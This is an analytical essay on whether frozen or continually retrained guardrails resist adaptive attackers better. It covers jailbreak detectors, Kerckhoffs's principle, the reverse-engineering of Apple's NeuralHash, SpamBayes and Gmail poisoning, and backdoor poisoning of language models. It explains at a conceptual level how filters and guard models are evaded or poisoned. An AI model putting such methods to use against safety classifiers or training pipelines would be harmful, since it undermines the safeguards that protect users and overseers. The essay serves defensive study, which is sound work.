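# Static and continually updated guardrails against adaptive attackers

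## Guardrails, filters and attackers who adapt

A guardrail is any rule, filter or classifier meant to block harmful inputs, outputs or actions in a computer system. Spam filters and antivirus software are familiar examples. Companies that offer large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) often add a separate program that checks what users type and what the model answers. Attackers try to get past all of these guardrails, and when one method stops working they look for another.

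A company can protect a chatbot with a list of forbidden words that it never updates, or with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell harmful text from harmless, which it retrains every week on fresh traffic. Attackers can study the word list for as long as it is in use, but they can't corrupt it through training data because it isn't trained. Retraining the classifier makes some of what attackers have learned about it out of date, but it also gives them a chance to influence the classifier, because some of the new training data comes from them.

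*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that retraining helps. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model past its safeguards) and 19,650 harmless queries, all dated between February and December 2023. When a detector was trained only on the first month, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Weekly retraining cut the share missed from 4% to 0.3% when the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. This retraining needed no new human labels after the first month, because it used the detector's own labels for new prompts.

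That result answers only part of the question. Both detectors were learned, so it doesn't show how a word list would perform. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers either did not know about the detector or did not try to evade it. The rise to 5.5% therefore reflects drift, as the jailbreaks in common use changed while the detector did not. An attacker who sets out to beat a particular filter is probably harder to stop.

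### How a guardrail works and how it errs

*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), defines a guardrail as a checkpoint that takes a piece of content, which may be the user's prompt, the model's response or the model's internal features, and returns "allow" or "block". After a block, the user gets a stock refusal. By this definition, a jailbreak succeeds only if the guardrail returns "allow" and the model produces harmful content. Because the model may refuse an attack that the guardrail missed, the survey counts attacks that get past the guardrail separately from attacks that end in a harmful answer, and the two figures are not comparable.

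Most guardrails are filters, which take items such as emails, files or prompts one at a time and block some of them. Blocking a harmless item is a false positive, and letting a harmful one through is a false negative. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) ties each error to a security goal. False negatives damage integrity, since attackers reach what the filter was meant to protect. False positives damage availability, since legitimate users can't get their work done. An attacker may want either error. The paper's example of one who wants false positives is an unscrupulous merchant who would like a filter to block a competing web shop's customers.

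Many filters first compute a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the filter blocks. Suppose 10,000 messages arrive in a day and 100 of them are harmful. The same filter might then give these counts at two settings:

| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, let through (false negatives) | Harmless, blocked (false positives) | Harmless, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96 | 4 | 198 | 9,702 |
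| 0.9 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 9,890 |

At the lower threshold, the filter misses only 4% of harmful messages and blocks 2% of harmless ones. Because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, two thirds of the messages it blocks are harmless. Raising the threshold nearly eliminates these false positives but lets through five times as many harmful messages.

A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate, because an operator can raise it by accepting more false positives. Evaluators usually address this by comparing miss rates at a fixed false positive rate. Piet and colleagues fixed it at 1% and found that PromptGuard, a ready-made classifier, missed 13.1% of jailbreaks, while their weekly retrained detector missed 0.2%. A word list has no score threshold to adjust, but each added word can likewise catch more attacks and may also block more harmless requests.

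### Written or learned, frozen or updated

A filter's rules can be written by people or learned from data, and either kind of filter can be left unchanged or updated after deployment. These two distinctions are easy to confuse because people often leave hand-written filters alone, and "machine learning" sounds like something that goes on learning. A trained model usually doesn't keep learning after deployment. Once training stops, its parameters (the numbers that training set) are as fixed as the text of a word list.

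| | Frozen after deployment | Updated during use |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by people** | A regular expression nobody has touched since launch | An antivirus signature feed |
| **Learned from data** | An open-weight guard model, used as downloaded | A classifier retrained on new attacks |

A regular expression is a pattern that describes strings of characters, such as sixteen digits in groups of four. If a developer uses one to catch card numbers sent to a chatbot and nobody updates it afterwards, it is a written, frozen guardrail.

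An antivirus signature is also a pattern, one that identifies a known malicious program or family of programs, but the vendor keeps sending new ones. Microsoft continually updates the threat information in its antimalware products. One update from 18 October 2026, according to Microsoft's *Change logs for security intelligence update version 1.461.88.0* (2026), added no new detections at all and revised existing ones, among them an entry for the Mirai malware on Linux. So updating a written filter includes a good deal of repair to old rules. (Commercial antivirus products now contain learned models too, so the signatures are only the written part of what they ship.)

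Llama Guard 4 is an example of a guardrail that is learned and then frozen. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes it as a 12-billion-parameter safeguard model that detects problematic prompts and responses and is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. It is open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters. Meta may release a successor, but the copy on a company's server stays the same until somebody replaces it.

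*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned guardrail that the security company Sangfor Technologies runs in production and updates as new threats appear. When staff confirm that a new kind of attack or harmful topic is getting through, they supply at least 30 examples. Language models expand these into about 4,000 training samples, half harmful and half harmless. A second stage checks the samples and weights them towards the deployed guardrail's mistakes, and a third retrains the guardrail and tests the result. Handling a new threat this way takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. The manual process it replaced took 40 to 90 hours of work. In its first two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over.

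Ming and colleagues also describe guardrails that are updated without retraining. In some, operators revise the rules or prompts around an unchanged model. Others store past attacks and look them up when a new prompt arrives. They think both are weak against new kinds of attack, because an attack in an unfamiliar form matches none of the old rules and the memory contains only past attacks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) presents a system similar to the second kind, which summarises the characteristics of attacks in a continuously updated knowledge base. In tests on more than ten representative jailbreaks, it detected 93.1% of attacks at the input side.

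Recent papers on language models mostly use "static" for the guardrails in the left-hand column of the table. Ming and colleagues use it for guardrails "trained once and frozen at release", and *DARWIN* (2026) uses it for guardrails that developers train on fixed datasets and do not change after deployment. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) adds that legitimate users change too, which discussions of attackers tend to omit. A frozen filter can therefore produce more false positives over time even when nobody attacks it. All of these papers describe static guardrails as inadequate, but each also introduces an adaptive guardrail of its own, which is a reason to treat that verdict with some caution and look at the measurements.

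The 2025 survey by Wang and colleagues defines static and dynamic guardrails in two ways. Its introduction calls static guardrails predefined and dynamic ones adaptive, which seems to separate fixed guardrails from updated ones. In its taxonomy, however, a static guardrail inspects the input without modifying it. A dynamic guardrail alters the input, for example with small perturbations, to try to disrupt an attack while preserving the meaning. By the second definition, a program that has perturbed prompts in the same way for five years is dynamic, and a classifier that engineers retrain weekly is static if it doesn't modify the input. The labels therefore don't indicate whether a guardrail will change over time, which is what matters here.

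### What the attacker knows, and how many tries

An adaptive attacker changes tactics based on what they know or observe about the defence. How much danger they pose depends a great deal on their access to the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attackers by their knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send queries and observe the responses. Gray-box attackers fall in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters.

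Some systems return a score for each query, and others return only the decision. An attacker who can see the score knows, even after a failed attempt, whether the last change brought the message closer to the threshold. If the system returns only the decision, every failure looks the same until an attempt gets through. Withholding the score slows attackers down but does not stop them. NIST reports that recent black-box techniques can evade machine-learning classifiers with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000.

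Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) pointed out in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that even a refusal such as "Request denied" helps an attacker map which inputs a system accepts. An attacker who knows the learning algorithm might need only a few good probes, while one who has no idea what kind of boundary the filter draws might need an impractical number, proportional to the whole space of inputs. They assume that attackers do know the algorithm, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public.

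The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on where the filter runs. On a company's own server, each attempt leaves a record, and the company can close the account. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that anyone with access to a public classifier can check in advance whether an attack will pass wherever the same classifier is in use. A downloadable guard model gives the attacker this access, along with full internals, exact scores and unlimited attempts that the defender never sees. A secret regular expression on a server reveals only a yes or no per request, so it may well be harder to study than the guard model, although it is a far simpler program.

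Researchers have tended to test their proposed defences against weak attackers. NIST's taxonomy notes the field's history of publishing defences that passed such tests and then failed against stronger attackers, and it calls for evaluation against attackers who adapt to the defence. Real attackers often need little sophistication. In one case described in the taxonomy, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive it, using simple image edits rather than the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

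### Evasion and poisoning

An attacker can get past a filter by evasion or poisoning. In evasion, the attacker finds or makes a harmful item that the current filter lets through. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data from which the filter learns, so that the next version makes the errors the attacker wants. Barreno and colleagues drew this distinction in 2006 under different names. Poisoning is a "causative" attack in their terms, meaning one that alters the training process through influence over the training data. Evasion is the main use of their "exploratory" attacks, which leave training alone and work by probing or offline analysis.

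Two further distinctions complete their scheme. An attack may aim at integrity or at availability, and it may target one particular item or any of a broad class. Since the three distinctions are independent, they give eight types of attack. The 2010 paper illustrates them with a spam filter:

| | Integrity: spam gets in | Availability: normal mail suffers |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | The attacker mis-trains the filter so that a coming spam campaign will pass | The attacker mis-trains the filter so that it blocks legitimate mail |
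| **Exploratory** | The attacker disguises spam so that the existing filter misses it | The attacker causes a flood of unwanted mail to someone's inbox |

Each cell has a targeted version (one chosen message or one victim) and an indiscriminate version.

Attackers can evade any guardrail, whether people wrote it or trained it, because every filter makes mistakes. Poisoning is possible only if the attacker's data can influence how the filter is built or updated. A regular expression that nobody changes is therefore safe from poisoning. A frozen guard model was exposed while its developers were gathering training data but not after release, and a retrained classifier is exposed again with every update. Written rules can also be poisoned if software generates them from samples of malicious traffic. One of the first known poisoning attacks, in 2006, targeted a system that generated signatures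 this way to detect computer worms.

Many learning methods assume that a filter's future inputs will resemble its training data, which Barreno and colleagues call the stationarity assumption. Attackers deliberately violate this assumption. A filter that trains continuously depends on it less, which is the argument for updating. But continuous training also gives attackers a chance to influence how the filter's behaviour changes, and a gradual attack of this sort may be hard to detect.

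An attacker's chance to influence retraining depends on who or what selects the training data. At Sangfor, a person confirms each new threat before retraining begins, and language models write most of the training samples, so an outsider's messages have only an indirect influence. The weekly detector of Piet and colleagues has no such check. It uses its own verdicts as training labels, so a jailbreak it misses enters the next training set labeled "harmless". The method worked about as well as retraining with human labels on every sample when attackers were not trying to exploit this weakness, but the experiment did not show how well it would work against attackers who were.

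## What Kerckhoffs's principle implies for a filter

Cryptographers have long faced enemies with unlimited time to study a fixed system. Their standard answer is Kerckhoffs's principle, which says that the system's security should depend only on a small key. This works well for ciphers but is harder to apply to filters, because it isn't obvious that a filter has a key.

### Kerckhoffs and Shannon

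Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), set out six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could use among themselves indefinitely. One was that the system must not need secrecy, so that its capture by the enemy would cause no trouble. Another was that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they wanted. The key is the short word or number that determines how the cipher scrambles a message.

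Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the tables, codebooks or machines that a method needs, not the key. He thought these could not stay secret once many people had them, since the enemy might capture a copy in any engagement. He would have condemned the French army's codebook of the time for this reason alone. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

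The American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), turned this principle into the assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". He called the assumption pessimistic and therefore safe. He also thought it realistic in the long run, because designers should expect an enemy to find out their system. He defined a secrecy system as a family of ways to scramble a message, with the key picking one. The enemy may know the family but not which member the sender chose. A system with only one way to scramble has no secrecy, because the enemy can undo it as easily as the recipient can.

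One of Shannon's examples, the Vigenère cipher, shows why a replaceable key makes publicity harmless. The correspondents number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and write the key repeatedly under the message. They then add each pair of numbers, subtracting 26 if the total is above 25. With the key GAH, "now is the" becomes TODOSANE:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Message** | N | O | W | I | S | T | H | E |
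| **Key** | G | A | H | G | A | H | G | A |
| **Sent** | T | O | D | O | S | A | N | E |

An enemy who captures the instructions still has to work out which of 26³ = 17,576 three-letter keys the correspondents chose. If the key leaks, the correspondents can pick another without rewriting the instructions or retraining the clerks. Changing the key from GAH to DOG, for example, turns the same message into QCCLGZKS. Shannon showed that in this cipher, when all keys are equally likely, every key leaves the enemy with essentially the same problem, so the new key is as good as the old one.

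A three-letter key is far too short today, since a computer can try every combination almost instantly. But a vast number of keys isn't enough to make a cipher secure. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of English enciphered this way usually have only one possible solution. Publishing the method is harmless only if the method is strong, which was the first requirement on Kerckhoffs's list.

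Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries argued that a weak cipher was good enough if its users could change the key at will. Kerckhoffs agreed that keys had to be easy to change, but he thought it a mistake to count on armies changing them often enough during a long campaign. Until the key changes, he pointed out, an enemy who has solved one message can instantly read every other message in the same key.

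### Looking for a filter's key

Suppose a chatbot company blocks any prompt that contains one of 500 forbidden words, and the list leaks. The company has no key like GAH to replace, because a fixed word list is, in Shannon's terms, a system with only one member. It could write a different list, but it chose those 500 words because harmful requests tend to contain them, and another 500 would probably work worse. The list resembles Kerckhoffs's codebook more than his key, because it is large, it does the filtering itself, and replacing it means rebuilding the filter.

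Filters also differ from ciphers in what an attacker has to achieve. Breaking a cipher means recovering a message or a key, whereas beating a filter takes only one harmful item that gets through, and the attacker may never learn why it did. So even a well-kept secret may not help. Let *G(k)* be the set of harmful items that a filter lets through when its secret setting is *k*. Changing *k* can stop an item that is in only some of these sets, but an item that is in all of them will get through whatever the setting is.

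Several parts of a filter might nevertheless serve as a key. The verdicts below follow from how each one works, not from experiments.

| Candidate | Small? | Secret? | Replaceable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of a scoring filter | Yes, one number | Only until attackers probe it | Yes, within a narrow range |
| Random choice among filters | Yes, one draw | Yes, if the operator draws afresh for each item | Yes, at no cost |
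| Hidden test prompt | Yes, a short string | Yes, unless the model reveals it | Yes, for every request |
| Secret selection of features | Yes, one number can generate it | Partly, since decisions give clues | Yes, usually with retraining |
| Policy text | Fairly, a written document | Yes, if the operator doesn't publish it | Yes, without retraining |

A secret threshold is the weakest candidate for a filter's key. If the operator sets it in hundredths between 0 and 1, there are only about 100 possible values, and an attacker who can make messages with known scores can find the right one in about seven attempts by repeatedly halving the range. The attacker may not even need to find it, because a harmful message that scores below the lowest threshold the operator can use without too many false positives also gets through at every higher threshold.

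Choosing a filter at random for each message does better. Suppose an operator has ten filters, and an attacker has written a message that gets past three of them. Even if the attacker knows all ten, they can't predict which one will be used, so each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, so the operator also has to limit attempts. A message that gets past all ten filters succeeds every time. The protection therefore depends on how many gaps the filters share, and filters trained on similar data may share many.

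Hidden test prompts look most like keys. To detect text that hijacks a language model, a defender can give the model the suspect text along with a secret test, such as an instruction to repeat a random string. If the model doesn't repeat the string, the text has probably hijacked it, and the filter blocks the text. The defender can generate a new string for each request, so knowing an old one doesn't help an attacker. But the attacker doesn't need the string if the text can make the model do something harmful and still pass the test. A longer or better-hidden string doesn't rule this out, so experiments are needed to find out whether attackers can write such text.

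A spam filter with keyed features might score messages using a secret selection of 500 words from a list of 1,000. There are about 10²⁹⁹ possible selections, far more than the letter-replacement cipher has keys. As with that cipher, the number is a poor guide to security. Spam that avoids all 1,000 words gets through under every selection. The filter also loses some accuracy by ignoring half of the words, whereas a cipher whose keys are all equally good has no such loss.

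A newer kind of filter takes the policy text as an input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that take a developer's written policy and the content to judge, reason about how the policy applies, and return a verdict. The developer can change the policy by editing the text, whereas a conventional safety classifier has to be retrained because it learns only from examples that people labelled under the policy. OpenAI uses an internal version of this approach, and when it launches a new model it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks.

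Developers can keep their policies secret, though not all will. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for the model, which attackers can also read. The greater difficulty is that developers can't pick a new policy at random, as the correspondents picked DOG, because a policy defines what counts as harmful and the new text has to forbid roughly the same things as the old one. The model that reads the policy also stays the same, and anyone can download it and practise on it. A jailbreak that works by confusing the model may therefore survive many rewordings of the policy.

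Rewriting the policy is more like repairing a rule than changing a key. It is still useful because a developer who discovers a gap can try to close it the same day. But OpenAI warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can perform better than the reasoning model that applies the policy, and that this model is slow and expensive to run on all content. For its own products, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to decide which content the reasoning model should examine. If those classifiers don't flag an attack, the reasoning model never checks it against the policy, so rewriting the policy can't stop it.

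### The "permanent known target" argument

If nothing in a fixed filter works like a key, there is a simple argument that the filter must fail:

1. Attackers will learn how the filter works.
2. The filter has gaps, meaning harmful items that it lets through.
3. Attackers can find the gaps cheaply.
4. The filter never changes.
5. Therefore, attackers will beat it indefinitely.

The argument has some force. If the filter always gives the same answer to the same input, an input that gets through once will still get through next year. This closely parallels Kerckhoffs's warning about unchanged keys, since attackers can reuse a single discovery and share it. The conclusion applies only to the filter, though. The operator might close the attacker's account, or the language model behind the filter might refuse the request.

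Kerckhoffs's principle began as advice to designers to plan as if the enemy knew the system, and Shannon added the prediction that the enemy would eventually learn it. Applied to a filter, the principle implies only that attackers will learn how it works. It gives no reason to think that a particular filter has gaps or that gaps are easy to find.

Those claims need evidence of their own, and they aren't true of every filter. If a mail server rejects every message with an attachment, publishing the rule doesn't help anyone get an attachment through, provided the server recognises attachments correctly. A filter that has to recognise dangerous requests in ordinary language is much more vulnerable, because people can phrase a request in endless ways. An evaluation has to measure how much it costs attackers to find phrasings that work, and compare that cost with what they stand to gain. A search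 that costs $1,000 would deter someone sending a single spam message, but probably not someone planning to send a million.

The premise that the filter never changes is true of a static guardrail by definition. It is also the only premise that the operator can make false at will, by updating the filter. But an update does less than a new key, because it may close only the gaps that the operator knows about.

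The argument doesn't depend on who wrote the rules, so it applies equally to a learned classifier that nobody retrains, even though the classifier may be a better filter than a fixed word list. For Llama Guard 4, Meta's downloadable guard model, attackers had all the parameters from the day of release. They have to search a classifier differently, because a person can find the gaps in a word list by reading it but can't do the same with 12 billion parameters. But anyone with the parameters can calculate how each small change to an input affects the model's output, and have a computer follow the most promising changes. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) found that these calculations made most of their attacks on a neural network rather easy.

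### How Apple's NeuralHash became public

The network that Struppek and colleagues attacked belonged to Apple. In August 2021, Apple announced a system to detect known images of child sexual abuse among photos that people upload to iCloud. Apple's *Security Threat Model Review* (2021) describes the design. Software on each device would compute a NeuralHash for every photo, a 96-bit string meant to stay the same when someone resizes or compresses the image. The system would compare this string with an encrypted database of hashes of known abuse images.

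A neural network with 1.8 million parameters turns the image into 128 numbers. The software multiplies these by a fixed matrix of random numbers to get 96 results, and the sign of each result gives one bit of the string. As Apple pointed out, NeuralHash is not a classifier, because it recognises copies of particular images and cannot identify abuse in new ones. But it is a learned function that stays frozen between operating system releases, so it is a fair test of whether such a function can stay secret.

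On 18 August, MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reported that a developer had found Apple's NeuralHash algorithm hidden in an earlier release, iOS 14.3, and rebuilt it. Another user soon produced two different images with the same hash. Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the final one. The cryptographer Matthew Green expected the final version to have collisions too.

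Struppek and colleagues then extracted the network and the matrix from a Mac. They took 10,000 ordinary images and tried to alter each one slightly so that its hash would match an entry in a stand-in database built from 20,580 pictures of dogs. They succeeded with about 91%. In a real system these would be false positives, and someone could use them to overwhelm the reviewers or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

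Apple did not rely on keeping NeuralHash secret, so NeuralHash isn't a clean example of a broken secret. Apple said that researchers could inspect the code, and it added other checks after the match. Its servers would be unable to decrypt anything until an account had about 30 matching images. A second, independent hash on the servers would then test the matches, and people would review any that remained. Educated Guesswork's blog post *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* therefore concluded that the collision changed little. Schneier on Security's *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) was harsher, complaining that Apple seemed never to have considered how adversaries would treat the system as a whole.

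The calmer view seems right for false positives but not for evasion, because the later checks examine only images that NeuralHash has already matched. If someone alters an abuse image so that its hash changes, it never reaches the second hash or the human reviewers. NeuralHash, which anyone could copy from a device, was therefore the only defence against that attack.

The random matrix might have served as a key, but Apple distributed the same software to everyone, so extracting it from one device exposed it for all of them. Replacing the matrix would have required a new operating system release and a new hash for every image in the database. Apple couldn't compute those hashes itself, because it doesn't hold the images. If the network assigns two images the same 128 numbers, they would also still get the same hash under a new matrix.

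Apple later withdrew the plan, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026) that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices and that its current purpose is undisclosed. They also write that the design of any system that scans content on users' devices cannot stay secret.

### What hiding a filter is worth

A critic of the "permanent known target" argument could correctly reply that hiding a filter still makes an attacker's work slower and more expensive. Kerckhoffs asked for a system that doesn't need secrecy, and a defender can build one and still keep its details private. A word list that a few employees maintain on one server might stay secret for years.

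How hard a filter is to attack depends on what the defender hides. Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, attacked the function using only the hashes it produced, not its parameters. In 10,000 trials they changed the hash every time, and the altered images were on average almost indistinguishable from the originals. So hiding the parameters alone would have given Apple little protection. But Bhatia and Meng assumed that an attacker could compute as many hashes as they liked, which is easy when the function runs on the attacker's own phone. A server that limits attempts and returns only "allow" or "block" would be harder to attack this way.

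PhotoDNA, Microsoft's older tool for finding known abuse images, shows the same thing for a function that people designed by hand. Microsoft has never published the algorithm, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel could find no public account of its mathematical steps. Leaked code nevertheless lets anyone run it. Using that code on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, they found different-looking faces whose hashes were close enough to count as a match under thresholds in use. They didn't need to know how the function worked. (Microsoft continues to update PhotoDNA, so it isn't a static guardrail, but its design was still a secret in many hands.)

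Secrecy also makes a filter's faults harder for outsiders to check. A widely repeated estimate puts PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced it to a 2019 report by one of the tool's creators, which does not explain how he derived it. Their own results for faces, at the stricter of two thresholds, imply a similar rate of about one false match in every 20 billion pairs of images. But an image compared with a million others has a million chances to match, so about 1 image in 20,000 would be falsely matched. Without knowing the method behind the original estimate, outsiders can't tell whether it is a rate per pair or per image.

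Obscurity also loses much of its value when the filter never changes, because the attacker pays to find a gap once and can then use it repeatedly. Suppose the search costs $10,000 and each harmful message that gets through earns $5. The attacker breaks even after 2,000 messages. If hiding the filter doubles the cost of the search, the attacker needs 4,000. That might protect a filter that few people have reason to attack, but a large spam operation could send that many messages in minutes.

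## What a filter gains by not learning

A filter that never changes leaves its gaps open, but no update can make it worse, and an intruder has no update channel to hijack. Last year's test results still hold because the filter's behaviour doesn't drift. If people wrote its rules, attackers have no training data to corrupt, and an auditor can read the rules and reproduce any verdict.

That is a good case, but it confuses being hand-written with being frozen. A classifier that nobody retrains is only frozen, and a word list that staff edit every week is only hand-written, so comparing them can show which property a benefit comes from.

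| Claimed benefit | Classifier that nobody retrains | Word list edited every week |
|---|---|---|
| No training data to poison | Only after release | Yes, but attackers may influence the edits |
| Rules that people can read | No | Yes |
| Same verdict on the same message | Yes | Only between edits |
| Old test results stay valid | Yes | In part |
| No drift in behaviour | Yes | No |
| No update channel to hijack | Yes | No |

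Most of these benefits come from freezing the filter, so a frozen learned classifier can have them too. Readability, however, comes from writing the rules by hand. Both practices help protect against poisoning.

### Audits, tests and updates

An auditor can read a list of 500 forbidden words in an hour and find out exactly why the list blocked a message, but can learn almost nothing by reading a classifier's parameters. Written rules have this advantage whether or not anyone updates them, though it shrinks as the number of rules grows and they start to interact.

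A frozen classifier, even one without readable rules, returns the same verdict on the same message every time, provided the software that runs it adds no randomness. An operator can therefore check a complaint from last year by running the message again. Retraining removes this guarantee because the new model may return a different verdict. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) found that classifiers of toxic text with similar average accuracy can disagree about individual texts. A different random seed, the number that determines a model's starting parameters, may be enough to cause the disagreement. A company that retrains every week might delete a comment on Friday that it would have allowed on Monday, even though its policy and its filter's accuracy haven't changed.

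Retraining also makes old test results unreliable. Suppose a filter judges 950 of 1,000 test messages correctly and a retrained version gets 960 right. The new version may have fixed 30 errors and introduced 20, and an operator who compares only the totals won't notice the 20. Researchers call these new errors negative flips. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that they are common when developers update language classifiers. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes the same problem for resistance to attack, where the new model may be easy to fool on inputs where the old one was robust. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no universal signal predicts which inputs an updated language model will newly get wrong, so the safe course is to rerun every test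 after every update.

Editing a word list is less disruptive than retraining a learned filter. If staff only add words, the list still blocks everything it blocked before, so earlier tests of what it blocks remain valid, and they need to retest only whether it now blocks harmless messages. Deleting a word or adding an exception can invalidate those results.

A proof about a filter remains valid as long as the filter doesn't change. A developer may be able to prove that a regular expression matches every card number written as four groups of four digits, and the proof holds until someone edits the expression or replaces the program that interprets it. Freezing a neural network would also preserve any proof about it, but developers can rarely prove much about a large network.

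Neither tests nor proofs show how well a frozen filter will work on next year's messages, because the messages it receives change over time. This is why the jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues trained once and never updated got worse over nine months.

The update channel is a separate risk, because an intruder who controls it doesn't need to fool the filter. In January 2026, hackers broke into an update server for the antivirus product eScan, and for about two hours the server sent customers a malicious file. According to SecurityWeek's *eScan Antivirus Delivers Malware in Supply Chain Attack*, the file blocked later updates, so the company couldn't repair the affected machines automatically. Customers had to ask its support staff for a tool instead. eScan confirmed the break-in but said it had found no evidence for a security firm's claim that the file downloaded more malware.

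A filter that accepts no updates avoids the risk of an intruder using its update channel, whether its rules are written or learned. For other filters, the danger depends partly on what the channel can deliver. eScan's could deliver programs. Through a channel that accepted only lists of words, an intruder could still do harm by adding or deleting rules, but could not run software on customers' machines.

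### How training mail can corrupt a spam filter

SpamBayes is a free spam filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times by 2008. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, published that year, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested how much damage an attacker could do to the filter just by sending it mail. They imagined an organisation that retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can write messages but can't choose their labels, and every attack message enters the training set correctly labelled as spam.

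SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Leaving out a small adjustment for rare words, the formula is

*score = s / (s + h)*

where *s* is the fraction of spam messages that contain the word and *h* is the fraction of legitimate messages that do. The filter then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most telling words into a score for the whole message. By default, it treats a message as legitimate up to 0.15 and as spam above 0.9, and labels anything in between "unsure".

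Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and an attacker adds 101 spam messages that all contain two words from ordinary business mail:

| | Legitimate messages with the word | Spam with the word, before | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 500 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Rare word | 20 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

All the labels are correct, but the filter now treats the rare word as a sign of spam. If the attack covers enough words, the filter starts to mistake ordinary mail for spam.

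Nelson and colleagues ran this kind of attack on a training set of 10,000 real emails, half of them spam. When attack messages made up 1% of the training set, the most effective practical version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. They judged that most users would then get no benefit from the filter. A user who turns it off receives all the spam, so an attack that causes false positives can help an ordinary spammer.

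The attack was less subtle than the 1% figure suggests, because its messages were enormous. At 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined. A limit on message length might have weakened the attack, although Nelson and colleagues thought attackers could adapt to such checks.

The same study also tested a targeted attack, in which the attacker wants the filter to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. With 300 attack messages added to a mailbox of 5,000, an attacker who could guess only 30% of the words in the target email changed how the filter classified it 60% of the time. This attack is harder to notice because most other mail still arrives normally.

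One experimental defence measured the effect of each message before training on it. It trained small filters with and without the message and compared their verdicts on 50 test emails. Each message from the broad attack reduced the number of correct verdicts on legitimate mail by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these figures removed every attack message and no ordinary spam. The method failed against the targeted attack because that attack affects a future email that isn't in the test set.

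Their other defence was to reset the filter's two thresholds after each round of training, on the theory that the attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. SpamBayes then never labelled legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when the attack made up only 1% of the mail.

These were laboratory experiments on archived mail, but spammers have also tried to poison a working service. Elie Bursztein of Google writes in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Unlike the SpamBayes attackers, these spammers could supply false labels, and they wanted the filter to let spam through rather than block legitimate mail. Bursztein doesn't report how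 much damage they did, so this is good evidence that spammers try poisoning but not that it works against a well-defended filter.

Filters for language models have the same problem. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that corrupting about 1% of the training data could make a retrained jailbreak classifier block harmless requests or miss harmful ones.

A frozen classifier avoids such attacks after its release, but it keeps the effects of any poison in its original training data. Guard models are often language models themselves, trained on more text than anyone could read. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes to see how many malicious documents an attacker would need to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. The number stayed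 nearly constant, although the largest training set was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. A company that downloads a guard model is therefore trusting data it has never seen, even if it never updates the model. Writing its own word list avoids this risk, which is an advantage of written rules over frozen learned ones.

### Written rules that attackers can steer

Research on computer worms, programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine, suggests that attackers may be able to poison a filter even if staff write its new rules by hand after every attack.

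In the early 2000s, researchers built systems that wrote worm signatures automatically, because people were too slow. *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) explains that the first attacks may come soon after a vulnerability is discovered. The systems collected samples of suspicious traffic and looked for what the samples had in common. The result was often a rule that a person could read and might have written, such as "block any traffic that contains all of these strings".

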